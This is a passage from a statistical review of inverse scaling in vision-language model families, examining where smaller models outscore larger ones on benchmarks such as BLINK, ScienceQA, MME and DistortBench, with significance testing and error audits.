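Scores rarely decline steadily as models grow. The cases cover 171 combinations of a family and a subtask, and in 87% of these the family's scores both rise and fall with size. Another 20 of the 171 belong to Molmo 2, which has only two sizes, so its scores cannot do both. That leaves two or three combinations in which a family with at least three sizes gets steadily worse. One is Gemma 3 on ScienceQA's Basic Economic Principles, where the 12B scores 15.5 points below the 4B and the 27B scores 23.9 points below the 12B.

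Reversals are rarer still between the smallest and largest models of a family. Saxena and colleagues compared these models on all 222 subtasks for the three families with more than two sizes, and the smaller model was ahead by 5 or more in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Qwen3-VL 2B beat the 235B-A22B in four of these, and Gemma 3 4B beat the 27B in the other five. InternVL3.5 1B never beat the 241B-A28B by that margin. By contrast, 197 of the 375 reversals were between neighbouring sizes.

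A flip also has to be a real mistake by the larger model. When GPT-5.4 sorted a sample of 1,300 flips, it classed 97.4% as genuine errors and the rest as faulty or ambiguous questions. It found none where the larger model had the right answer in the wrong format. The researchers were stricter when they checked by hand, but they still classed most flips as genuine errors. Bad scoring is therefore not the main source of flips, but luck could still explain them, because two equally good models also make genuine errors on different questions.

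### Correcting for ten thousand tests

Running thousands of tests will produce some small $p$-values by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level wrongly found at least one model better than another in 19% of runs. The same problem appeared on a small scale in real data. Among six language models with similar scores on 1,497 text questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for multiple tests, and three did afterward.

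The vision-language study has 10,434 comparisons, and 133 of the 375 cases have $p$ below 0.05. These 133 are all the reversals in the study that reach this level, because the narrowest split that does so is 5 to 0, which already meets the rule for a case. If every pair of models were equally good, even the cautious 2% false-alarm rate that Fagerland and colleagues measured would produce more, about 200. But the larger model is usually better, which makes chance reversals less likely, so some of the 133 may well be real.

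To find out which ones, Saxena and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results a researcher declares significant. As *Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control* sets it out, the procedure sorts the $M$ $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

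$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\alpha}{M}$$

Here $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest $p$-value and $\alpha$ is the accepted false discovery rate, here 5%. Every result up to rank $k$ counts as significant. According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, the smallest $p$-value has the same cutoff as under the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, but all the others have much looser cutoffs.

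With 10,434 tests, the $p$-value cutoff is about 0.000005 at rank 1 and rises by the same amount with each further rank. Sixteen reversals pass, so their cutoff is 0.000077. Qwen3-VL 32B's 17 to 1 win over the 235B-A22B on Autonomous Driving has a $p$-value of 0.000072, so it passes. The 2B's 23 to 4 win over the same model has a higher Net (19 instead of 16), but it fails because its $p$-value is 0.00016.

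| Net | Cases | $p$ below 0.05, uncorrected | Significant after correcting for the 375 cases | Significant after correcting for all 10,434 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 183 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–10 | 76 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| 11–15 | 68 | 49 | 16 | 0 |
| 16–20 | 32 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| 21 or more | 16 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 375 | 133 | 54 | 16 |

The rightmost column is the fairest. Saxena and colleagues picked the 375 cases from thousands because the smaller model had a clear lead in them, so correcting for only those 375 tests leaves out the rest of the cases they searched.

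They then ran the test in the opposite direction and found that the larger model wins significantly in 2,478 comparisons, about 155 for every significant reversal. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff loosens as more results pass. The cutoff is about 0.012 for the larger models' wins, compared with 0.000077 for reversals. With a plain cutoff of 0.05 in both directions, there would be 133 reversals and at least 2,478 wins, a ratio of more than 18 to one.

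The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with certain kinds of positive dependence. These tests are not independent, since each model appears in several pairs and all the pairs in a family share the same questions. If a middle-sized model does badly on a subtask by chance, its lead over smaller models shrinks and larger models' lead over it grows, so some of the tests are negatively correlated. Saxena and colleagues call their $p$-values exploratory for this reason, and because they chose the cases using the same data that they tested.

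Small leads are also unstable across repeated runs. When the researchers reran six of the strongest BLINK cases, changing only the hardware, Net moved by up to 11 in either direction. Qwen3-VL 4B's lead over the 30B-A3B on Jigsaw fell from 36 to 25. All six leads remained well above zero, but 259 of the 375 cases have a Net of 10 or less, and a swing of 11 could erase any of them.

### Restricting the comparisons

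Some of the 375 cases depend on ranking models by total parameters, which puts Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B above the 4B. Saxena and colleagues repeated the count for several subsets of the pairs.

| Pairs of models included | Pairs | Comparisons | Cases | Rate | Subtasks with cases in three or more families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47 | 10,434 | 375 | 3.6% | 13 |
| Larger model has at least twice the total parameters | 44 | 9,768 | 326 | 3.3% | 11 |
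| Larger model has at least twice the active parameters | 37 | 8,214 | 239 | 2.9% | 11 |
| Dense models only | 25 | 5,550 | 193 | 3.5% | 8 |
| Same type and size of vision encoder | 27 | 5,994 | 271 | 4.5% | 10 |

Requiring a twofold difference in active parameters changes the results most. It removes only ten pairs of models, but those pairs contain 136 reversals, more than a third of the total. Nine of the ten compare a mixture-of-experts model with a smaller dense one. The requirement also removes the strongest reversal, in which the 4B model beats the 30B-A3B on Jigsaw. Other reversals remain, and they are almost as common among dense models as in the full set.

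The encoder restriction addresses the possibility that the larger model may have lost because of its vision encoder rather than its language model. In almost three quarters of the cases, the two models have the same type and size of encoder. The encoders differ in the other 104, but in every such case from InternVL3.5 the larger model has the much larger encoder, so a smaller encoder can't explain its loss. Reversals are about half as common in pairs with different encoders (2.3%) as in pairs with matching encoders (4.5%). Better encoders may be helping the larger models, but pairs with different encoders also tend to be further apart in size.

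Sixteen reversals in the published flip counts are significant at the 0.000077 cutoff, and they can be sorted by the restrictions. Each row lists the smaller, winning model first.

| Family and subtask | Models | FlipInv to FlipNorm | Both dense | Twice the active parameters | Same encoder type and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, Jigsaw | 4B, 30B-A3B | 45 to 9 | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-VL, Jigsaw | 4B, 32B | 44 to 11 | Yes | Yes | No |
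| Qwen3-VL, Multi-view Reasoning | 2B, 32B | 37 to 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-VL, Multi-view Reasoning | 8B, 32B | 38 to 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL, Autonomous Driving | 8B, 235B-A22B | 18 to 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL, Autonomous Driving | 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | 23 to 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL, Autonomous Driving | 32B, 235B-A22B | 17 to 1 | No | No | Yes |
| InternVL3.5, Forensic Detection | 2B, 4B, 8B and 14B, each against 30B-A3B | 30, 29, 28 and 29 to 0 | No | No | Yes |
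| InternVL3.5, Cross-image Matching | 14B, 30B-A3B | 21 to 2 | No | No | Yes |
| InternVL3.5, Celebrity | 8B, 14B | 31 to 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemma 3, Basic Economic Principles | 4B, 27B | 31 to 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3, Particle Motion and Energy | 12B, 27B | 18 to 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Molmo 2, Jigsaw | 4B, 8B | 43 to 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four reversals, from three model families, meet all three conditions. They cover Jigsaw, Multi-view Reasoning (which asks which way a camera moved between two frames) and two ScienceQA topics. They are the study's best evidence that a model can get worse at something as its language backbone grows, although the models in each pair may still differ in training.

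The two ScienceQA results deserve extra caution. On Particle Motion and Energy, Gemma 3 drops from 95.1% at 12B to 51.2% at 27B. Of the 41 questions, the 27B misses 18 that the 12B answers correctly, and it corrects none of the 12B's errors. If the questions in a topic closely resemble each other, a single misunderstanding could cause all 18 misses, but McNemar's test treats them as independent. Mandujano Reyes simulated tests with groups of related questions and found that ignoring the grouping made the standard error of a model's score too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1.

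### Whether the same subtasks recur across families

One model's failure on a subtask could be an accident of its training, but failures on the same subtask in several families would suggest that something about the task is responsible. Thirteen subtasks have cases in at least three of the four families, and 29 more have cases in exactly two. Of the 13, five are in BLINK, three each in MMMU and MMT-Bench, and one each in MME and MMBench. Only BLINK's Multi-view Reasoning has cases in all four families.

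InternVL3.5 has cases in 76 of the 222 subtasks, Qwen3-VL in 54, Gemma 3 in 21 and Molmo 2 in 20. If each family's cases fell on subtasks at random, about four subtasks would have cases in three or more families. The actual number is 13. Part of the excess comes from how a case is defined, because subtasks with many questions and frequent disagreements reach a Net of 5 more easily in every family.

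The families are also not fully independent, because they share language models. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, all six Qwen3-VL sizes started from Qwen3 language models. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3 models for every InternVL3.5 size in the comparison, and Clark and colleagues used them for both sizes of Molmo 2. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) treats the 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo 2 as a controlled comparison of vision components because all three use the same Qwen3-8B. A weakness that appears between Qwen3's 4B and 8B language models could therefore show up in all three families.

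Gemma 3 is the only family with a different language model, and it has cases in only five of the 13 subtasks: Multi-view Reasoning, Autonomous Driving, Relation Reasoning, Organic Chemistry and Investment. Its leads are small, with a Net of 13 on Investment and at most 8 on the others. If the threshold is raised to a Net of 10, only four subtasks still recur in three families (Jigsaw, Multi-view Reasoning, MME's Scene and MMBench's Coarse Perception), and Gemma 3 is not one of the three in any of them. Two subtasks still recur at a threshold of 15, and none do at 20.

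The replication is good evidence that the reversals are not scattered at random, but much weaker evidence that any large model would struggle with these tasks. Saxena and colleagues make no causal claim. Because models in a family differ in more than size, they suggest training several sizes with one fully published recipe to isolate the effect of parameter count. They tested only open-weight models. About a quarter of the cases persisted when the models were allowed to reason step by step.

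If larger models saw more of the benchmark questions in training, that would raise their scores and hide some cases where a smaller model is better. This could help explain the larger models' 2,478 significant wins, but not their 16 significant losses.

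## The visual tasks on which larger models lose

Five of the 13 subtasks that reverse in three or more families come from *BLINK*. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024) built it by turning 14 classic computer-vision problems into 3,807 multiple-choice questions that people can mostly answer at a glance. They chose problems that are hard to put into words, and checked this by giving the text-only GPT-4 a detailed caption in place of each image. With captions, GPT-4 beat GPT-4V, which receives the image itself, on MMBench, but did no better than random guessing on BLINK.

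The table describes the five tasks. The human scores come from the test half of BLINK, while Saxena and colleagues used the validation half.

| Task | What the question shows and asks | Options | Chance | Human score | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | A picture with one corner missing: which piece fits? | 2 | 50% | 99.0% | 16 |
| Multi-view Reasoning | Two frames from a video of an object: did the camera move left or right? | 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 22 |
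| Forensic Detection | Four images of similar scenes: which one is a real photograph? | 4 | 25% | 100% | 13 |
| Object Localization | Two boxes drawn on a picture: which fits the named object better? | 2 | 50% | 98.0% | 10 |
| Relative Reflectance | Two marked points: which surface is darker, or are they about the same? | 3 | 33% | 95.1% | 11 |

The six strongest BLINK cases were re-run with the answer options in their original order and then rearranged. These re-runs give actual scores for both models, which can be compared with chance.

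| Task and models | Chance | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller, options rearranged | Larger, options rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, Qwen3-VL 4B and 30B-A3B | 50 | 80.7 | 64.0 | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| Jigsaw, Qwen3-VL 4B and 32B | 50 | 80.7 | 60.7 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| Jigsaw, Molmo 2 4B and 8B | 50 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 80.7 | 54.0 |
| Multi-view Reasoning, Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B | 50 | 51.9 | 24.1 | 49.6 | 28.6 |
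| Multi-view Reasoning, Qwen3-VL 2B and 32B | 50 | 51.9 | 24.1 | 46.6 | 28.6 |
| Forensic Detection, InternVL3.5 2B and 30B-A3B | 25 | 23.5 | 2.3 | 20.5 to 22.7 | 3.8 to 7.6 |

The smaller model scores higher in every row, but only its Jigsaw score shows that it can do the task. On Multi-view Reasoning and Forensic Detection, it scores about what guessing would, and the larger model scores far below that. These scores suggest that the larger model is systematically wrong on those two tasks and has not lost a skill that the smaller one had, though this is an inference and not a finding of the study.

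### Jigsaw

Fu and colleagues cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and kept three pieces from the upper left corner. The correct answer is the central piece, which completes the 2 × 2 block, and the wrong answer is another piece chosen at random. To choose correctly, a model has to match shapes, colours and textures across the edges.

In order of total parameters, Qwen3-VL's six models score 64.7, 84.0, 71.3, 60.0, 62.0 and 70.7%. Only the 4B and 30B-A3B scores appear directly in the study; the others follow from the published gaps. Guessing on 150 two-option questions gives 50% on average, with a standard error of about 4 points, so every size has some ability at the task, and the 4B has by far the most. From the 4B upwards, in order of active parameters, the scores fall from 84.0 to 71.3, 70.7 and 62.0%, although the middle two are effectively tied.

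The 4B model also beats the 8B on Jigsaw in the other two families that use Qwen3 language models, by 20.7 points in Molmo 2 and 4.0 in InternVL3.5. The gap in Qwen3-VL is 12.7 points. Gemma 3 has no case of a smaller model beating a larger one on this task.

The 4B models may be the unusual ones. *The Cost of Language* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL 7B, from the generation before Qwen3-VL, scored 55.3% on Jigsaw, which is hard to tell from chance. The 4B's 84% is therefore a large jump, and the larger Qwen3-VL models could have improved less. The explanation doesn't change the choice of model for these puzzles, because the 4B solves most of them and the 32B misses more than a third.

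The order of the options also matters. When Saxena and colleagues swapped the two pieces, Qwen3-VL 32B improved from 60.7% to 70.0% and the 4B's net lead shrank from 30 questions to 9. So part of the 32B's weakness in the original order came from sensitivity to where the right answer appeared. But for Molmo 2, the swap increased the 4B's lead from 32 questions to 40.

### Multi-view Reasoning

The images for this task come from videos in which the camera circles everyday objects. Fu and colleagues picked two frames from each video and worked out how the camera had moved between them. They reduced the answer to left or right because people struggle to describe three-dimensional motion precisely.

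Qwen3-VL 32B gets 32 of the 133 questions right. Guessing would get about 66, with a standard error of about six, so the 32B is six standard errors below chance. Reversing all its answers would raise its accuracy to 75.9%, compared with the 8B's 51.9%. The 32B's answers therefore contain more information about the camera's direction than the 8B's, but with the directions swapped.

No size of Qwen3-VL appears to be good at the task. In the main run, the 8B beat the other sizes by 0.8 to 22.6 points. If it scored about 52% there, as it did in the re-run, the 2B scored about 51%, the 4B 46%, the 30B-A3B 44%, the 235B-A22B 41% and the 32B 29%. That would put the 2B and 8B near chance and the other sizes below it.

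One published example shows two frames with a light blue thermos, and the correct answer is that the camera moved right. Qwen3-VL 2B answers "right", reasoning that the thermos shifted right in the picture. But objects shift left when the camera slides right, so this reasoning does not support the answer. The 32B describes the frames in much the same way but answers "left". A single example proves little, though this one fits the idea that the 2B's correct answers are often luck.

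Multi-view Reasoning recurs in all four families only if the Molmo 2 case is counted, and that case is weak evidence about the effect of size. The 4B alone is right on 73 of the 133 questions and the 8B alone on 58. Each question has two options, so the models gave opposite answers on 131 questions and agreed on only two. Two models that answered from the pictures would hardly ever disagree this often. The simplest explanation is that one nearly always answered "left" and the other nearly always "right", in which case the winner depends on which answer is more common in the test. The smaller model's lead is also small in Gemma 3's two cases, at a net 7 questions each.

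Older results from Fu and colleagues show signs of the same behavior. Of the 17 models they tested, six scored exactly 41.35% (55 of 133 questions) and two, including GPT-4V, scored exactly 58.65% (78 of 133). A model that always gives the same answer would get one of these two scores, so even a result above 50% may not reflect any ability to judge camera motion.

### Forensic Detection

Fu and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make fake images from captions of ordinary scenes. They then searched online for real photographs that matched the captions. People identified the real photograph every time.

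InternVL3.5's failure is confined to the 30B-A3B. In the main run, the 2B, 4B, 8B and 14B all scored 21 to 23 points higher than the 30B-A3B, and all four correctly answered every question that it did. If the 30B-A3B scored about 2% in that run too, the four smaller models were all within a point or two of the 25% expected from guessing. Neither the 38B nor the 241B-A28B trails any smaller model by as many as five questions on this task.

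Neither chance nor a bias toward one answer letter explains the 30B-A3B's score, so the model probably responds to some difference between the images and tends to choose the generated ones. Small models can fail in the same way. In 2024, Fu and colleagues reported a score of 3.8% on this task for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-internLM2.

Qwen3-VL's reversals on Forensic Detection are smaller. The 4B leads both the 32B and the 235B-A22B by 15.2 points, the 30B-A3B by 12.1 and the 8B by 4.5. In one published example, the 4B and 8B choose the real photograph and describe the water spray in the other three images as unnaturally clean. The 235B-A22B, when asked to reason step by step, rejects the real photograph because the texture of its pillars looks "almost too perfect". It chooses a generated image and describes the water spray in it as realistic.

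Current proprietary models do much better on BLINK. In *Space-X*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured overall scores of 82.1% for GPT-6 Sol, 89.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 93.2% for Gemini 4 Argon, close to the human average of 95.7%. On Forensic Detection, GPT-6 Sol scored 82.6% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Multi-view Reasoning remains hard, with scores of 64.7% and 70.7% respectively, although GPT-6 Sol gained 21.8 points when it had spatial tools and a memory for what it had already worked out. The developers do not publish parameter counts, so these scores can't be placed on the size curves, but they show that both tasks are within reach of vision-language models.

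### Boxes and surface colours

In Object Localization, the wrong box is the correct one with random changes to its position and size. Qwen3-VL 4B is again the best in its family. It leads the 8B by 9.0 points, the 32B by 8.2, the 235B-A22B by 4.9 and the 30B-A3B by 18.0.

In Relative Reflectance, a model must judge the colour of surfaces regardless of the light falling on them. The strongest reversal on this task is between Qwen3-VL's two largest models, where the 32B scores 12.7 points higher than the 235B-A22B. In one example, point A is on a pale wall and point B is on a dark grey sofa. The 235B-A22B places both points on the sofa and answers that their colours are about the same. The reasoning is sound given that placement, but the model has mislocated point A. Fu and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 20% of the 140 GPT-4V errors they examined by hand.

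### Traffic scenes and places

MMT-Bench's Autonomous Driving category has 100 questions about road scenes, such as the one about the colour of the traffic lights. On that question, Qwen3-VL 2B correctly answers red and the 235B-A22B answers yellow. Across the category, the 235B-A22B scores below the other models in its family by these margins:

| Smaller Qwen3-VL model | Lead over the 235B-A22B (points) |
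|---|---|
| 2B | 19 |
| 4B | 14 |
| 8B | 17 |
| 30B-A3B | 23 |
| 32B | 16 |

The five smaller models are within nine points of each other and show no upward trend with size. In the other two families with cases here, a larger model loses by much less. Gemma 3 12B leads the 27B by 8 questions, and InternVL3.5 2B leads the 4B by 5. The pattern therefore recurs across three families, but only one case is a clear failure and the other two are narrow leads.

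In MME's Scene subtask, models judge whether a picture shows a particular kind of place, and chance is 50%. Smaller models beat larger ones in 21 cases, almost as many as in Multi-view Reasoning, but the margins are tiny. The largest is InternVL3.5 8B's lead of 16 out of 400 questions, or 4.0 points, over the 241B-A28B. Qwen3-VL 235B-A22B trails the five smaller models in its family by 1.5 to 2.8 points. The largest models score 90% or more on MME as a whole, so these reversals reflect slightly different error rates among models that do well on it. With 400 questions, a net lead of 5 questions is also easy to reach.

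The other MME reversals involve recognising particular people, buildings and works of art. InternVL3.5 14B answers "no" when asked whether the actor in a red box is Arnold Schwarzenegger, while the 8B correctly answers "yes". The 14B answers 25 fewer questions correctly than the 8B on celebrities, 20 fewer on landmarks, 13 fewer on artworks and 9 fewer on scenes. These 67 questions more than account for the 14B's 2.4-point deficit in overall MME score, which is about 57 questions.

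### Gemma 3 on school science

The largest gaps in percentage points are Gemma 3's on ScienceQA. A typical question in the Particle Motion and Energy topic shows two containers of particles and asks which sample is hotter, with "neither" as a third option. On this topic, the 4B scores 85.4%, the 12B 95.1% and the 27B 51.2%. The 27B is probably still above chance, which is about a third for such questions, but it lacks most of an ability that both smaller models clearly have, so this case resembles Jigsaw more than Forensic Detection.

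On the 110 Magnets questions, the 27B trails the 12B by 11.8 points and the 4B by 10.0. These gaps are smaller than the one on Basic Economic Principles, where the 27B trails the 4B by 39.4 points.

Losses on these topics explain why Gemma 3's overall ScienceQA score barely improves from 12B to 27B. The 27B answers 18 fewer questions correctly on Particle Motion and Energy, 17 fewer on Basic Economic Principles, 13 fewer on Magnets and 6 fewer on Solutions, 54 in total. Its overall score still rises by half a point, or about 10 questions, so it must gain about 64 questions on the rest of the test, an improvement of nearly four points there.

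| ScienceQA questions | Number | Change from Gemma 3 12B to 27B |
|---|---|---|
| The four topics above | 276 | 54 fewer correct |
| All others | 1,741 | about 64 more correct |
| Whole test | 2,017 | about 10 more correct |

Nothing suggests that the questions are inherently hard for large models. InternVL3.5 has no cases on ScienceQA in 840 comparisons, and Molmo 2 has none in 30. Qwen3-VL has seven, but none are on these four topics and none have a net lead above 9. The Gemma 3 sizes share one frozen vision encoder, so the 27B's failure must come from the language model, the projector or the training.

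### Tasks with few reversals

Reversals are much rarer on diagrams and mathematics problems. AI2D has 9 in 611 comparisons and MathVista has 3 in 235, compared with 95 in 658 on BLINK. Among comparisons where the larger model has at least twice the active parameters, AI2D has four reversals and MathVista has none.

AI2D asks multiple-choice questions about school-science diagrams, such as food webs, the rock cycle and the phases of the moon. A smaller model beats a larger one in nine cases, eight in InternVL3.5 and one in Molmo 2, while Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 have none. The strongest case is on moon phases and equinoxes, where InternVL3.5 30B-A3B beats the 38B by 5.8 points over 277 questions. In the food-web category, which has 1,162 questions, the larger model loses twice, by 0.4 and 0.6 points.

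On MathVista, larger models lose in three cases, on word problems, geometry and general questions about images, by 3.4 to 4.3 points. In one geometry question, a line touches a circle at one point and the model has to find an angle. InternVL3.5 8B draws the radius to that point and correctly gets 40 degrees, while the 14B applies the wrong relation and fails. The 14B is still 0.9 points ahead on MathVista overall.

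Larger models score much higher on both MathVista and AI2D, so a smaller model needs an unusually lucky or strong result to finish ahead. Qwen3-VL's largest model scores 24.3 points higher than its smallest on MathVista and 12.9 points higher on AI2D.

The low counts also depend on how finely a benchmark divides its questions. MathVista has five broad subtasks, so a larger model could fail on one kind of problem and make up the loss on others in the same subtask. If ScienceQA were a single category, Gemma 3 27B would finish about 10 questions ahead of the 12B, and none of the collapses described above would appear between those two models. ScienceQA's case rate is even lower than that of AI2D or MathVista, but its cases include the widest gaps. Reversals can therefore be large on a benchmark where they are rare.

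### Checking that the errors are real

Saxena and colleagues reviewed up to ten flips from each case and found that most were genuine errors by the larger model. GPT-5.4 judged each flip from the images, the official answer and both replies, without being given the models' names or sizes. Claude Opus 4.6 then repeated the review as a second opinion, and three of the researchers labelled 127 of the questions by hand.

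| Judge | Questions | Genuine error | Faulty or ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1,300 | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| Researchers, individually | 127 | 79.5 to 86.6% | 13.4 to 20.5% |
| Researchers, majority vote | 127 | 84.3% | 15.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 classed 10.5% of the questions as faulty or ambiguous, four times GPT-5.4's share. The two models gave the same label to 90.8% of questions, but about 87% would match by chance, because both models labeled nearly every question a genuine error. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, is only 0.30. Agreement among the three researchers was 0.65 on a comparable measure, so their labels are more trustworthy.

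The 15.7% probably overstates how many flips come from bad questions, because the researchers deliberately oversampled questions that either model had flagged as faulty, to have enough to examine. The faulty questions they found are concentrated in MME and in benchmarks of specialist knowledge. On BLINK and ScienceQA, both people and models judged nearly all the flips to be genuine errors. The doubtful labels therefore matter most for subtasks like MME Scene, where a few wrong official answers could create or erase a lead of 5 to 16 questions.

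The sample also left out replies that were empty or a single non-letter character, so the review can't show how often a larger model lost because it failed to give a usable answer.

A genuine error by the larger model also does not mean that the smaller one solved the question. The judges explained why the larger model failed, and their categories do not separate skilled correct answers from lucky ones. If Qwen3-VL 32B gives the wrong camera direction and the 8B guesses the right one, the flip counts as a genuine error. The review makes it more credible that the Jigsaw and Gemma 3 reversals reflect lost ability, because the smaller models score far above chance there, but it can't do the same for Multi-view Reasoning.

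## Tests built to measure perception

BLINK has at most 150 questions for each of the tasks above, too few to distinguish models that differ by a few points. Other researchers have built their own tests of basic visual abilities and given them to several sizes of the same family. These tests vary widely in length. If two models score around 50% and make their mistakes independently, the gap between them must be at least about 1.2 points on 13,500 questions to be significant at the 5% level, about 6 points on 500 questions, and about 21 points on 43 questions.

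### Damaged photographs

*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) measures how well models recognise damage to a photograph. It applies 27 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, to 100 photographs at five strengths each, which gives 13,500 pictures with one question each. The model sees only the damaged picture and chooses among four combinations of type and strength, such as moderate Gaussian blur, so chance is 25%. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions and averaged 60.2%.

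| Family | Sizes | DistortBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | 56.1, 51.8, 61.9, 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 33.7, 46.6, 47.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8B, 14B, 38B | 44.4, 43.4, 52.6 |

When the models answer directly, Qwen3.5 4B scores 4.3 points higher than the 9B. This gap is far outside sampling error, since the 95% interval around each score extends less than one point in either direction. The 4B also leads in all six categories of damage, by margins from 1.3 points on compression to 6.4 on blur. The intervals assume that the questions are independent, although each photograph appears in 135 of them. Even if the true standard error is 2.1 times as large, the biggest factor in Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the gap is more than three standard errors wide. But when the models reason first, the 9B leads by 55.0% to 53.1%.

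The other drop in the Qwen3.5 family, from the dense 27B to the 35B-A3B, disappears when the models are ordered by active parameters, because the 35B-A3B then comes before the 27B, but the dip at 9B remains.

Gemma 3's scores suggest that a larger language model can make better use of the same image features. The 4B and 12B use the same frozen encoder, but the 12B scores 12.9 points higher overall. More than half of that gain comes from colour, where the score rises from 26.4% to 50.8%, and from brightness and contrast, where it rises from 19.4%, which is below chance, to 38.0%. The 27B scores only 0.9 points higher overall than the 12B, which is within sampling error.

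InternVL3.5 scores 1.0 point lower at 14B than at 8B, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors. It then gains 9.2 points at 38B, the size with the much larger vision encoder. Although the two smaller models nearly tie overall, the 14B is 8.0 points better on colour and 4.0 to 4.5 points worse on blur, noise and spatial damage such as rotation.

Size helps most when the damage is faint. Qwen3.5 27B leads the 4B by more than 9 points at the two mildest levels of damage, but they score almost the same at the strongest level, 73.0% and 72.9%.

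The answer options could let a model find the correct answer without looking at the picture. One wrong option has the right type and the wrong strength, another has the right strength and the wrong type, and the third has both wrong. The correct answer is therefore usually the only option that shares its type with one wrong option and its strength with another. The best score is 61.9%, so no model uses this pattern reliably. But partial use would raise scores for reasons unrelated to vision, and a stronger language model might be more likely to find the pattern.

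*SenseBench* (2026) covers similar ground with satellite images. Its 7,300 single-image questions ask whether a picture is damaged, what the damage is and how severe it is, and the overall score averages the three question types. Qwen3-VL improves from 57.0% at 8B to 64.6% at 32B, but InternVL3.5 gets slightly worse as it grows:

| InternVL3.5 size | Is it damaged? | What damage? | How severe? | Average |
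|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 56.6 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 14B | 53.1 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 45.7 |
| 38B | 57.7 | 50.3 | 25.5 | 44.5 |

The 38B is the best of the three at detecting and naming damage. Its average falls only because of the severity questions, which have three levels, so guessing would score about 33%. The 38B probably sees the damage well enough but grades it on a different scale from the test's. The decline also does not carry over to similar tests. The 38B is well ahead of the smaller models on DistortBench, which also requires both type and severity. The three sizes score almost the same (57.6%, 58.3% and 57.2%) when *SenseBench* gives them two pictures to compare.

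### Tasks that young children can do

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 500 multiple-choice questions, 50 for each of ten tasks. The tasks include reading a clock, counting shapes in a cluttered scene, following a tangled line and choosing a missing jigsaw piece. Three children aged six to seven averaged 95.3. Qwen3-VL scored 34.3 at 4B, 38.6 at 8B and 36.3 at "30B". Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this a "Scaling Law Paradox" and suggest that an overly powerful language model overrides what is in the picture, which they call semantic interference.

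The evidence for a drop is weak. The published figure is the average of six ability scores, and each task counts towards two of them. Working backwards with equal weights gives whole numbers of correct answers:

| Family | Sizes | KidVis score | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4B, 8B, 30B-A3B | 34.3, 38.6, 36.3 | 174, 194, 183 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4B, 8B, 14B, 38B | 31.7, 30.3, 34.1, 33.8 | 158, 151, 173, 167 |
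| LLaVA-NeXT | 8B, 72B, 110B | 23.8, 30.1, 29.8 | 121, 152, 149 |

Qwen3-VL 30B answers 11 fewer questions correctly than the 8B model. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the standard error of that difference would be about 15 questions. It is probably smaller, because models in a family tend to get the same questions right, but even if it were 10 questions, the drop would be only about one standard error. The 20-question gain from 4B to 8B is not significant either. The only difference between neighbouring sizes in the table that exceeds two standard errors is LLaVA-NeXT's gain of 31 questions from 8B to 72B.

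The only 30B Qwen3-VL model that Saxena and colleagues list is the 30B-A3B, which has about 3B active parameters. The 8B is therefore the largest of the three Qwen3-VL models by active parameters, and it has the highest score.

*BabyVision* (2026) has 388 puzzles that need little language or general knowledge, such as finding the odd one out, tracing a path through a maze and counting stacked blocks. About two thirds of them require a written answer with no options, so guessing adds little. Adults score 94.1%. The Qwen3-VL thinking models scored as follows, averaged over three runs:

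| Category | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 12.1 | 12.7 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Visual tracking | 14.9 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| Spatial perception | 19.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 | 20.9 |
| Pattern recognition | 14.4 | 15.0 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| All questions | 14.6 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 22.2 |

The 4B's lead over the 8B is about six puzzles, well within sampling error, while the 235B-A22B leads the 4B by 7.6 points, nearly three standard errors. The gains come from telling similar shapes apart and recognising patterns. Tracking and spatial perception get worse up to 32B and then recover, but 388 puzzles split four ways are too few to establish this pattern. The most striking fall is on mazes, where the 4B solves 28.3% and the 32B 5.0%, though that category has only about 20 puzzles.

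Training the 8B model on similar puzzles with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers, raised its score from 13.1% to 17.9%. The 32B model without this training scored 17.4%.

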